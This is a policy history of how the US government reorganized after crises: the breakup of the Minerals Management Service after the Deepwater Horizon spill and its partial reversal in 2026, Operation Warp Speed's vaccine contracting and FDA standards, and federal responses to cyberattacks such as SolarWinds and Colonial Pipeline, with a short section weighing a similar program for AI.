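Congress merged 22 agencies into one department after the September 11 attacks, but the Interior Department split one agency into three after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill began on April 20, 2010, when oil and gas burst out of a well (a blowout) that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, in water nearly a mile deep. The explosion killed eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels by the government's estimate, making it the largest marine spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated the rig, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's income from it. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup within a month, and a later secretary reversed much of that order in July 2026.

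### One agency with three jobs

James Watt, an earlier interior secretary, ordered the merger that created MMS in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency in offshore operations. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 percent of the department's revenue, according to the Department of the Interior's press release *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). Its inspection budget that year was $23 million.

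The law required the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to develop offshore oil quickly and also to protect workers and the sea. These goals conflict whenever a safety check delays a well. Budget officials can count the revenue from a lease but not the blowouts that were prevented. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in May 2010, found that demand for lease revenue and pressure from companies had often pushed MMS toward development. In a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive" to promote drilling since its creation.

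MMS tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented safety management system that covered their contractors. The industry objected, and the agency did not adopt the rule until after the spill. Companies also complained about the cost of a proposal that they report more accidents and near misses, and the agency dropped it when the White House budget office agreed with them. For twenty years the budget for leasing and regulation fell or stayed flat while deepwater production boomed.

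MMS also managed the government's money badly. The commission mentions a drafting mistake in leases that was costing the country tens of billions of dollars. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the royalty office had accepted gifts from oil company employees and used drugs and had sex with some of them. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies, mostly before 2007.

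The last finding is hard to reconcile with a later, more favorable review. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found no compelling evidence that MMS or its successor had acted improperly in overseeing the industry. But nobody has linked the gifts in Lake Charles to the BP well, and an agency can favor development without corruption because its leaders hear more often from people who want permits.

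### Three bodies, two supervisors

On May 11, Salazar first proposed moving only safety and environmental enforcement into a separate office of about 300 people. The Center for Biological Diversity (2010), a campaign group, was among those who objected that this would leave environmental permits in the same division as revenue collection. On May 19, Salazar signed Secretarial Order 3299, which divided MMS into three.

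| Body | Job | Supervisor | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Collects and audits royalties, on land and offshore | Assistant secretary for policy, management and budget | October 2010 |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | Plans and sells leases, reviews environmental effects | Assistant secretary for land and minerals | October 2011 |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Reviews drilling permits, inspects rigs, penalizes violations | Assistant secretary for land and minerals | October 2011 |

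The Interior Department announced the split 29 days after the explosion but took more than sixteen months to carry it out. In the meantime, Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, ran leasing and safety together in a renamed agency.

Salazar did not need a vote in Congress, because a 1950 reorganization plan lets the secretary rearrange the department's work. That July, the House passed a bill that would have written the new bodies into law, but the Senate never voted on it.

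The order separated the revenue collectors from leasing more fully than it did the inspectors. According to the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), the leasing and safety bureaus had separate directors but reported to the same assistant secretary. If the directors disagreed about a risky project, the official who settled the dispute was also responsible for leasing.

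### The moratorium goes to court

On May 28, 2010, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 that already had permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply the rigs, sued on June 7, and other shipping and shipyard companies joined the case. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension.

In his *Order and Reasons* (2010) for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, Judge Feldman accepted that the department could stop drilling to prevent serious harm. But he found that it had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous. The department's own report had described greater risks in water deeper than 1,000 feet, yet the suspension covered wells in more than 500 feet of water. He also found that Salazar had not considered stopping rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

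The report's summary also implied that seven engineering experts had endorsed the suspension. They had read a draft that proposed a narrower pause, and five of them publicly rejected the blanket suspension. The inspector general later traced the misleading impression to a White House edit.

Feldman gave weight to the estimated 150,000 jobs that depended directly on offshore operations and to the Gulf's 31 percent share of domestic oil production. He also reasoned that because nobody yet knew why the well had failed, the department should not assume that other wells were dangerous. A regulator could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion, since it can't clear other wells of a fault it hasn't identified. The ruling did not forbid a general halt, but it required the department to justify one with evidence it had had little time to collect.

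An appeals court refused on July 8 to reinstate the suspension, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later, Salazar replaced it with a second one that covered largely the same rigs but defined them by equipment instead of depth. He lifted the second suspension in October, some weeks early. In February 2011, Feldman held the department in contempt for issuing it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because the original ruling had not forbidden a new suspension.

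Drilling did not resume at once in October. The department now wanted companies to show that they could cap a runaway well, and it was the end of February 2011 before it approved the first new permit for the kind of deepwater drilling it had suspended. Like Suffolk County at Shoreham, the department lost in court but still got much of the delay it wanted, because no company could drill until an official signed its permit.

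### What the commission wanted

In January 2011, the National Commission called Salazar's split a significant improvement but said that it did not fully protect safety staff from pressure to raise production and revenue. The commission wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency. The agency would stay inside the Interior Department, but the president would appoint its director for five or six years, with Senate approval, and the director would need a background in engineering or a related field. Fees from oil companies would pay for the agency, as telephone companies' fees pay for the Federal Communications Commission. At the time, inspection fees covered about 3 percent of the regulator's budget.

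These proposals would have both divided and centralized authority. The commission wanted to separate the officials who promoted drilling from those who policed it. It also wanted to give the new agency much of the responsibility for offshore safety, which was spread among the Interior Department, the Coast Guard, the Transportation Department and others.

Congress passed no such statute, so the safety director got neither a fixed term nor legal independence. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Coast Guard still regulated floating rigs, a separate agency still regulated pipelines, and BOEM still approved exploration plans. Congress had given BSEE enough money to nearly double its inspectors in the Gulf, but it had not funded the regulators from lease revenue or strengthened protection for offshore workers who report dangers.

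The department also left out the commission's main proposal for how to regulate, the safety case used in the North Sea. A safety case requires a company to identify the hazards of a particular operation and show the regulator how it will control them before it starts work. The American system remained closer to an equipment checklist.

The National Academies consider the rule on safety management systems potentially the most important reform. MMS had wanted the rule for years, and the department issued it in autumn 2010, a year before BSEE existed, so the split did not bring it about. As Kingdon would predict, the disaster led the department to adopt a rule that had already been prepared.

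### The industry's center

The commission also asked oil companies to set up their own safety institute, modeled on bodies such as INPO in the nuclear industry. It wanted the institute to audit its members, compare their results at annual meetings and have the scores reported to company boards and insurers. To be credible, the institute had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and lobby.

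In March 2011, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own organization. It answered critics by pointing out that the center would belong to its separately funded standards and certification arm, which outside bodies audit. 24/7 Wall St. was unconvinced in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (2011).

The center has been useful but much weaker than INPO. By 2023 its members accounted for about 60 percent of offshore production, and a company could drill without joining. The National Academies found that chief executives did not gather there and put pressure on one another, and that fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing information. The center publishes safety data and guidance, and it set up the system for accrediting the auditors who check companies' safety management. Using API's existing offices saved money, and cutting the membership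 fee attracted smaller firms.

The difference from INPO is probably due more to leverage than to the connection with API. INPO was backed by an insurer and by the nuclear industry's shared fear of closure. The offshore industry has many more small operators and contractors, and drilling resumed within a year of the worst spill in its history.

BSEE also regularly incorporates API's technical standards into its regulations, which makes them binding. So API, the companies' trade association, still writes much of the text that the government enforces, whichever bureau enforces it.

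### What the split could and could not fix

GAO added the Interior Department's oversight of oil and gas to its high-risk list in February 2011, partly because it doubted that the department could reorganize and regulate at the same time. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) found that the two offshore bureaus were so closely connected that they needed formal agreements to coordinate. It also found that the inspection database lacked correction dates for about half of all violations, so the department could not promptly tell whether companies had fixed them.

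GAO's later audit, *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), was harsher. It found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. BSEE had hired a consultant twice but used neither the assessment nor the tools that resulted. In 2011 BSEE had made its regional environmental staff report to headquarters, so that regional managers could not subordinate environmental concerns to oil production. In February 2015 it put them back under the regional managers without documenting why. GAO added the restructuring to its high-risk list in 2017.

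GAO examined management, not accident rates, and there is no good measure of whether drilling became safer. The National Academies judged that the available incident data could not show how the risk of a major accident had changed over a decade. They viewed the split more favorably than GAO did and thought it gave BSEE a clear and focused safety mission. Both assessments can be right, because a bureau can have a clear mission and still lack written procedures, and many of the faults GAO found would have been just as bad in an undivided agency.

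The general argument for dividing such an agency is that a body that both promotes and polices a technology may do neither well. Its leaders can trade safety against output in private, and an inspector who objects is opposing one of the boss's own goals. Once separate bodies do the two jobs, a disagreement has to go to somebody else and is more likely to leave a record. The conflict remains after the split but moves up to whoever supervises both bodies, so it matters how separate they are.

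Britain separated offshore safety regulation from the promotion of production more fully than the United States did. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry recommended taking offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which promoted production. In 1991 the government moved it to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator, so an energy minister who wanted faster permits had to persuade another department.

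### Two of the three reunite

The first Trump administration considered merging BOEM and BSEE but did not do it. On April 3, 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge them, and some members of Congress seemed unfamiliar with the plan when reporters asked about it that month. On July 10, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order creating the Marine Minerals Administration, which now has both bureaus' powers. Burgum used the same 1950 authority that Salazar had used, so Congress again did not have to vote. The revenue office stays separate.

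Burgum gave his reasons in the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and their work overlapped. He also argued that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes to failures by companies, not to the way MMS was organized. The National Commission's findings only partly support the second claim. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, but it also found that MMS's mixture of duties had weakened the agency and exposed it to outside pressure.

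Burgum described the old conflict of interest as mainly between regulating drilling and collecting revenue, and the separate revenue office still solves that conflict. Salazar had also counted energy development among the conflicting missions, and the new administration again combines it with enforcement.

Several Democrats asked GAO to examine the merger, warning that it may be "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight and questioning a proposal to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The department promises that existing rules will stay in force. On August 3, the new administration proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) describes this as the Trump administration's second attempt to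 roll back those rules.

That does not show the merger weakened the rules. The first attempt came while the bureaus were separate, and a separate BSEE also relaxed its well control rules in 2019. The political views of the secretary who supervised both bureaus seem to have mattered more than whether the bureaus were separate. Matt Giacona, the merged agency's first acting director, announced in August that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

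Salazar's division of leasing from safety lasted less than fifteen years. A statute separates the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from the promoters of nuclear power, so no president has been able to undo that separation by order. Burgum gave the new agency's director until April 2027 to decide its structure, including who will have authority over the inspectors.

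## Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, had an end date almost from the start, unlike the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress built to last. The Trump administration announced the program on May 15, 2020, two months after declaring the pandemic a national emergency, whereas governments took five years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. The program put one team from two departments in charge of the money, contracts and logistics for vaccines. Americans got their first doses in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

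Outside the team, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, still decided whether each vaccine was good enough, and the states decided who got it first.

### One team from two departments

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense (DOD) set up the partnership in a June 2020 memorandum. The two secretaries co-chaired the partnership and named officials to lead work on vaccines, treatments, supply, security and contracting. Moncef Slaoui, who had led the vaccine business of the drug company GSK, was its chief scientific adviser. Gustave Perna, an Army general who specialized in logistics, ran its operations.

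Officials from HHS and DOD told auditors that the work had needed both HHS's scientific expertise and DOD's ability to buy and move things quickly, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). Two vaccine companies complained that at first they had to report the same information several times to different agencies and did not know who in the government made the decisions. The team was also small, with 76 people from the armed forces in September 2021, while hundreds of HHS employees worked on vaccines from inside their own agencies.

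The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $29.8 billion by September 2021. Congress had provided most of the early money through emergency spending laws in the spring of 2020, before the program was named.

### Paying for vaccines that might fail

Slaoui's group chose six vaccine candidates from about 100, according to Michigan Public (2021). Two used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus. Two used a harmless virus to carry in the instructions, and two delivered the viral protein itself. If one technology had failed, the other two might still have worked.

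A company normally finishes three stages of human trials before it pays for mass production, to avoid making millions of doses it may have to throw away. Operation Warp Speed had companies overlap some of the stages and start large-scale manufacturing during the trials, with the government carrying much of the financial risk. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that development otherwise generally followed traditional practice. Every company tested its vaccine on a small group before moving to large trials, and the first two vaccines were about 95 percent effective.

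| Company | Production deal for 100 million doses | Date | Payment before authorization | Emergency authorization in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | July 2020 | No | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | August 2020 | Yes | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | $1 billion | August 2020 | Yes | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2020 | Yes | July 2022 |
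| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | July 2020 | Yes | None |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | October 2020 | Yes | None |

These deals let the government buy doses long before anyone could use them. Pfizer agreed to a price of $19.50 a dose and would get nothing unless the FDA authorized its vaccine. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, could not have waited that long. It received $430 million for trials and other development in April 2020, then payments for reaching production milestones. Its price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 for winning authorization by the end of January. If the April money is spread over the first 100 million doses, the government paid Moderna at least as much per dose as it paid Pfizer, so the deals differed mainly in how they divided the risk.

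For five of the six companies, DOD used "other transaction agreements", which let the two sides negotiate terms without following most procurement law. This saved months and attracted firms that normally avoid government work. It also made the spending harder to follow, because when the money went through an industry consortium, the agencies did not publicly report which members received it.

The government gained much less control over the vaccine companies than its spending would suggest. According to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the companies kept most of the intellectual property. Five accepted a clause requiring them to license the formula to another manufacturer if they abandoned the vaccine, but the clause did not cover price increases or poor quality. The same five also let officials into their factories. Pfizer,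 which had taken no development money, refused both conditions. Slaoui later said he wished Pfizer had been more open with the government about its supply problems.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gave the program more leverage by letting it move its orders to the front of a supplier's line. All six vaccines got this priority. Officials acknowledged that these orders were starting to crowd out producers of other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine.

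Concentrating production also made a single failure more damaging. Emergent BioSolutions made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines at one plant in Baltimore. DOD had lent the plant quality control staff because Emergent could not hire enough. In early 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with an ingredient from AstraZeneca's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. None reached the public, partly because the FDA had not yet cleared the plant.

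Much of the science behind the vaccines predated Operation Warp Speed. Moderna gave its first volunteer an injection in March 2020, two months before the program existed. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency had offered the company up to $24.6 million for work on mRNA. Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, would probably have finished their vaccine without federal help. The program mainly increased the number of doses available, because factories were already running when the trial results came in. It also gave Moderna, which might otherwise have run short of cash, a better chance of succeeding.

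### The FDA publishes its standard

The officials who bought the vaccines and those who evaluated them worked for the same cabinet secretary. The FDA is part of HHS, and the health secretary has the legal power to authorize unlicensed products in an emergency but has delegated it to the FDA. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict when it both sold oil leases and inspected rigs. At HHS, the separation between buying and evaluating depended mostly on custom and on individual officials. Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine regulator, helped plan the program but returned to the agency in May 2020.

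President Trump had predicted a vaccine around the November 3 election. In September, FDA scientists drafted a standard that would make that timing nearly impossible. Companies would have to follow at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose, and the placebo group would need to have at least five severe cases of COVID-19. Pfizer's large trial had only begun in late July.

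Accounts differ on whether the White House blocked the standard. KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block* cites a New York Times report that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among those blocking it. GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) cites two unnamed officials who said it had only been going through the usual review. On October 6 the FDA put the standard in an appendix to a briefing paper for its outside advisers, and the White House budget office cleared the formal guidance the same day. Trump called it "Just another political hit job!"

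In 2022 a House subcommittee with a Democratic majority concluded that White House officials had objected to the two-month requirement, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes former FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn telling the panel that he had totally supported the science behind the guidance.

Industry mostly sided with the regulator. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reports that the trade group for biotechnology companies had asked the administration to publish the standard. Nine drug companies had pledged in September not to seek early approval. The companies had the same motive as the electric utilities that founded INPO after Three Mile Island. If one company's vaccine had failed in public, people would have refused the others too. Polls found that most Americans expected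 Trump to force the FDA to approve a vaccine early.

Pfizer announced its results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, when it had enough safety data. Without the FDA's two-month rule, it might have applied a few weeks earlier, while the virus was killing well over a thousand Americans a day. But vaccine supply was so short that December that an earlier start would have helped fewer people than the death rate implies. Nobody can measure how many people accepted a vaccine because the FDA had insisted on the rule.

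The FDA's guidance was not legally binding, but it worked because companies knew the agency would judge their applications by it and the advisers would discuss each vaccine in a public meeting. The White House could delay the guidance, but officials could not quietly authorize a vaccine over the objections of the FDA's scientists.

### States and the last mile

The team decided how many doses went to each of 64 jurisdictions (the states, the territories and a few large cities), but the jurisdictions decided who got them. An advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended an order that began with health workers and nursing home residents, but states did not have to follow it. Florida opened vaccination to everyone 65 and older in late December 2020, when the committee still put people aged 65 to 74 in a later group.

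On January 12, 2021, Health Secretary Alex Azar told all jurisdictions to do the same. He also announced that the government would release its entire supply instead of holding back second doses, and some states expected larger shipments. Three days later Azar said there was no stockpile of second doses to release, and Oregon's governor, Kate Brown, called it a "deception on a national scale".

State officials already had reason to be angry. In the second week of Pfizer deliveries, 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data got at least a quarter fewer doses than in the first. Azar announced a new formula for dividing the vaccine that would have rewarded states for using it quickly, but the next administration kept the old one. Local health departments had the least warning because federal planners dealt mainly with the states. Some did not know how many doses would arrive or when.

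By the time vaccinations began on December 14, the CDC had made about $340 million available to help states and cities prepare for them, less than 3 percent of what the federal government had committed to the vaccines. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had told senators in September that the states would need around $6 billion. Congress provided more than $3 billion in late December and another $7.5 billion in March 2021.

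The CDC lost influence during the same period. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the White House took control of the agency's public communications in February 2020, after a CDC briefing angered Trump. It also found that the administration took money from the agency and used it to put pro-Trump slogans into vaccine advertising. The vaccine team built its own database, Tiberius, to manage shipments, while states still ordered through a separate system that fed data into Tiberius. But most of the documented conflict was between the CDC and the White House, and there is little evidence that the CDC fought with the vaccine team.

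### Missing the targets

The administration set several targets, which got smaller as the deadline approached.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021 | 63.7 million released by January 31, 2021 |
| 40 million doses available by the end of 2020, announced in November | About 14 million distributed |
| 20 million doses distributed by the end of 2020, the revised goal | About 14 million |
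| 20 million people vaccinated by the end of 2020 | About 2.8 million had a first dose |

American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, traces the reduction from 40 million to 20 million doses. GAO counted 12.4 million doses distributed by December 30, while Perna gave a figure of more than 14 million that day. *Operation Warp Speed allocates 20 million vaccine doses by year's end*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, reported that the program had met its goal by counting doses assigned to states but not yet shipped. Contracts with Pfizer and Moderna required 55 million doses by the end of the year, far fewer than the original goal of 300 million but about four times what the program distributed. Slaoui told NPR that the team had set aggressive timelines knowing it might not meet them.

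The shortfall in deliveries was large, but the shortfall in vaccinations was much worse. By December 30, providers had given fewer than a quarter of the doses distributed. Some of this gap was a reporting lag, because clinics had three days to report each vaccination. Hospitals were also full of COVID-19 patients, and it was a holiday week. The states were responsible for vaccinations, but the federal government had planned their role late and funded it poorly. By March 27, 2021, providers had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or more than four-fifths.

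The Biden administration narrowed the gap partly by giving the federal government a larger role in delivery. It sent doses directly to pharmacies and community health centers, and FEMA helped run large vaccination sites. In March 2021 HHS directed every state to open vaccination to all adults by May 1, a date the White House later moved to April 19. But state and local officials said they initially knew little or nothing about the direct shipments to their areas, according to GAO's *HHS Agencies' Planned Reviews of Vaccine Distribution and Communication Efforts* (2021).

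### The end of the program

The founding memorandum was due to expire on January 31, 2021, eleven days after the next president's inauguration. The departments extended it to May and then to the end of the year. The new administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed but kept most of the structure. The partnership dissolved on December 31, 2021, and its work passed to a new office in the part of HHS that handles emergencies. DOD agreed to keep helping with purchases until at least September 2023.

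GAO doubted that HHS was ready. The department had too few people for security and supply work, and as of December 1 it had not taken over any of the supply tasks. HHS replied that it had completed the transfer on time. No disaster followed, but demand for vaccines was falling, so the successor office never faced a comparable test.

Some pieces of the program carried on. In 2023 HHS started Project NextGen, a $5 billion effort to develop better COVID-19 vaccines. Congress had also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. By mid-2025 the office had almost no staff, though it still existed in law.

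The mRNA work was easier to stop because Congress did not have to vote on it. In May 2025 HHS canceled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. On August 5 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the department would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that the vaccines did not protect well against upper airway infections. Many vaccine scientists objected that they had greatly reduced severe illness and death, and that no other method could produce a new vaccine as quickly. Trump, whose first administration had paid for the technology, let both decisions stand. In September he asked drug companies to prove that Operation Warp Speed had been as brilliant as people said.

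Marks, one of the people who had protected the FDA's independence in 2020, had already resigned under pressure from HHS in March 2025, accusing Kennedy of wanting confirmation of "misinformation and lies". The separation between buying vaccines and judging them had survived one president's anger, but no statute required the next health secretary to keep it.

### Why it ended and the department did not

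The partnership's legal form mattered more to its ending than its end date, which the two departments extended twice in 2021 and could have extended again. Two cabinet secretaries had created the partnership by agreement, so two secretaries could end it, whereas abolishing the Department of Homeland Security would take an act of Congress.

The 2002 merger also transferred whole agencies, with their employees, budgets and legal duties, while Operation Warp Speed borrowed people. The merged agencies had no old department to return to, but a colonel on the vaccine team still had an Army career, and a scientist from the National Institutes of Health still had a laboratory. Few officials stood to lose a job when the operation closed, and no congressional committee was specifically responsible for it.

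The program also had a task it could finish. By September 2021 the government had bought enough doses for every American. Preventing terrorism has no clear end, so the department never had an obvious time to close.

This history fits Higgs's ratchet badly, since most of the emergency machinery disappeared within two years. Avoiding lock-in had drawbacks, though, because a temporary team's habits are hard to recover and a technology that depends on the health secretary's discretion can quickly lose its funding. A statute might have protected the mRNA projects, but it would also have made it harder to end any that deserved it.

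### A Warp Speed for AI

Several writers have proposed a program like this for AI. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) starts from forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, could arrive during Trump's term. A congressional advisory commission on China had gone further in 2024, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the commission and says the government may seek more control as it recognizes AI's implications for national security.

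In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the government owned the main factories and the results, and decided who could know about them. In 1946 Congress transferred that monopoly to a permanent commission. Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, centralized the funding but left invention, patents and most production to competing companies, and the decision on safety to an agency outside the team. An AI program could copy either model, and people who use the names loosely may disagree about which one it should copy.

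The Warp Speed model would do little to make AI more capable. It addressed companies' unwillingness to mass-produce a vaccine that might fail. The leading AI companies already build enormous data centers ahead of demand with private money, so a government would gain little by paying them to go faster. If it wanted control, it would have to say so and find the legal power.

The model fits security better. Companies pay for protection against ordinary criminals, but protection against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and brings in few customers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to reach the highest level on a scale he helped develop for rating how well AI systems are protected from theft and sabotage. The program would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings. The government could promise in advance to buy computing from any data center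 that met the standard, as it promised to buy vaccines that met the FDA's standard. An independent body would need to test the data centers so that the government wasn't judging its own purchases.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* focuses on bringing together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols. Operation Warp Speed is a weak precedent for this, because the government dealt with each company separately and wanted all of them to produce more. After an AI disaster, the government might want companies to slow down or withdraw a product, and getting them to do that would be much harder than paying them to do what they already want to do.

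Pfizer's contract suggests how the leading AI companies would bargain. Pfizer could pay for its own trials, so it took no development money and kept federal officials out of its factories. An AI company with plenty of revenue could do the same, and a government that wanted inspectors inside the company's laboratories would then need a law requiring them.

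## Cyberattacks from 2017 to 2022

Operation Warp Speed was one team's response to a single huge crisis. In cybersecurity, the United States had several smaller crises within five years, and after most of them the government gave somebody a new power without moving existing powers. By 2023, 22 agencies ran 45 federal rules on reporting cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent for AI incidents because attackers strike private companies' computers, the damage can cross borders within hours, and nobody may know who did it for days.

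### Three attacks

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Chatham House reports that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for its own use until hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

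In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. The spies used the back door to get into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The government learned of this in December only because FireEye, a private security firm, discovered a breach of its own network and voluntarily disclosed it.

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, while drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast.

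### What Washington added

WannaCry did little damage in the United States, and Congress passed no law in direct response. The Department of Homeland Security had wanted a proper cybersecurity agency since before the attack, and in November 2018 Congress turned one of its offices into CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their computers. On the day the SolarWinds intrusion became public, it ordered them to disconnect the software. But it has very little power over companies. The main exception was a program that set security rules for chemical plants, and that program lapsed in July 2023 after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick renewal.

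The National Cyber Director, a White House post, also came from an existing plan. A congressional commission recommended it in March 2020, and Congress passed the bill creating it two days before the SolarWinds news broke. The director's office has a firmer legal basis than Tom Ridge's office had after September 11, and the Senate confirms its head. Its power over money is about the same, since it can review other agencies' cybersecurity budgets but cannot set them. President Biden also appointed a deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, so the White House had two cyber chiefs with overlapping jobs.

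The government's other measures did follow from the attacks. On May 12, 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline, Biden signed an executive order that his staff had been drafting for months because of SolarWinds. The order required federal agencies to encrypt their data and strengthen their login security, and it used the government's buying power to get safer software from suppliers. It could not bind companies that sold nothing to the government.

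Responsibility for pipeline security fell to TSA, the airport screening agency. The 2001 law that created TSA covers the security of all transport, including pipelines, but for twenty years TSA had only published voluntary guidelines for them. GAO found that TSA's pipeline security branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee in 2014. In 2018, two federal energy regulators suggested that Congress move the responsibility to a body such as the Energy Department. Congress ignored this proposal after Colonial shut down because TSA could already issue emergency directives without public comment.

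TSA issued its first directive within three weeks, requiring operators to report attacks to CISA within 12 hours, a limit it later relaxed to 24. A second directive followed in July. Operators complained that its required measures were suited to office computers and could disrupt the machinery controlling pumps and valves. A year later, TSA rewrote the directive to let operators choose their own methods.

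Biden's order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. Its 15 members came from government and from companies such as Google, and it could not compel anyone to testify. The order told the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board instead studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never reviewed SolarWinds. The board was much bolder in its 2024 report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email, where it blamed a string of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

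The Colonial attack contributed the most to the 2022 reporting law. The company had told the FBI about the attack but not CISA. CISA's acting director told senators that Colonial probably would not have contacted his agency without the FBI. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Operators of essential services will have to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

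The FBI and the Justice Department fought the bill because it sent the reports to CISA and not to them. Congress kept CISA as the recipient but required it to share each report with other agencies within a day. Business opposition had previously been the bigger obstacle. Ten years earlier, Senator Lieberman's bill for cybersecurity standards had failed after the Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

| Response | Time after the attack | What it takes to end it |
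|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 5 months after SolarWinds, 5 days after Colonial | A later order |
| TSA pipeline directives | 3 weeks after Colonial | TSA can let them expire |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | 9 months after Colonial | A decision by the homeland security secretary |
| CIRCIA | 10 months after Colonial | An act of Congress |

### One attack, many reports

CIRCIA also set up a council of agencies to count the existing reporting rules. The council's September 2023 report found 45 in force under 22 agencies and seven more proposed. The rules differed on which attacks companies had to report, how soon, and what information to include. Banks, for instance, had 36 hours to tell their regulator, while hospitals had up to 60 days to report stolen patient records.

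Consider a company with shares on the stock market that owns a gas pipeline and a large control center for the electric grid, and also does research for the Pentagon. Suppose that in January 2024 it found intruders in all three businesses. It would have owed at least these reports:

| Recipient | Deadline | When the clock started |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity industry's information center, and CISA | 1 hour | When the company decided that the attack met the grid rule's definition |
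| Department of Energy | 1 to 6 hours, depending on severity | At the incident |
| CISA again, under the pipeline directive | 24 hours | When the company identified the incident |
| Department of Defense | 72 hours | On discovery |
| Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days | When the company decided that the attack was material to investors |
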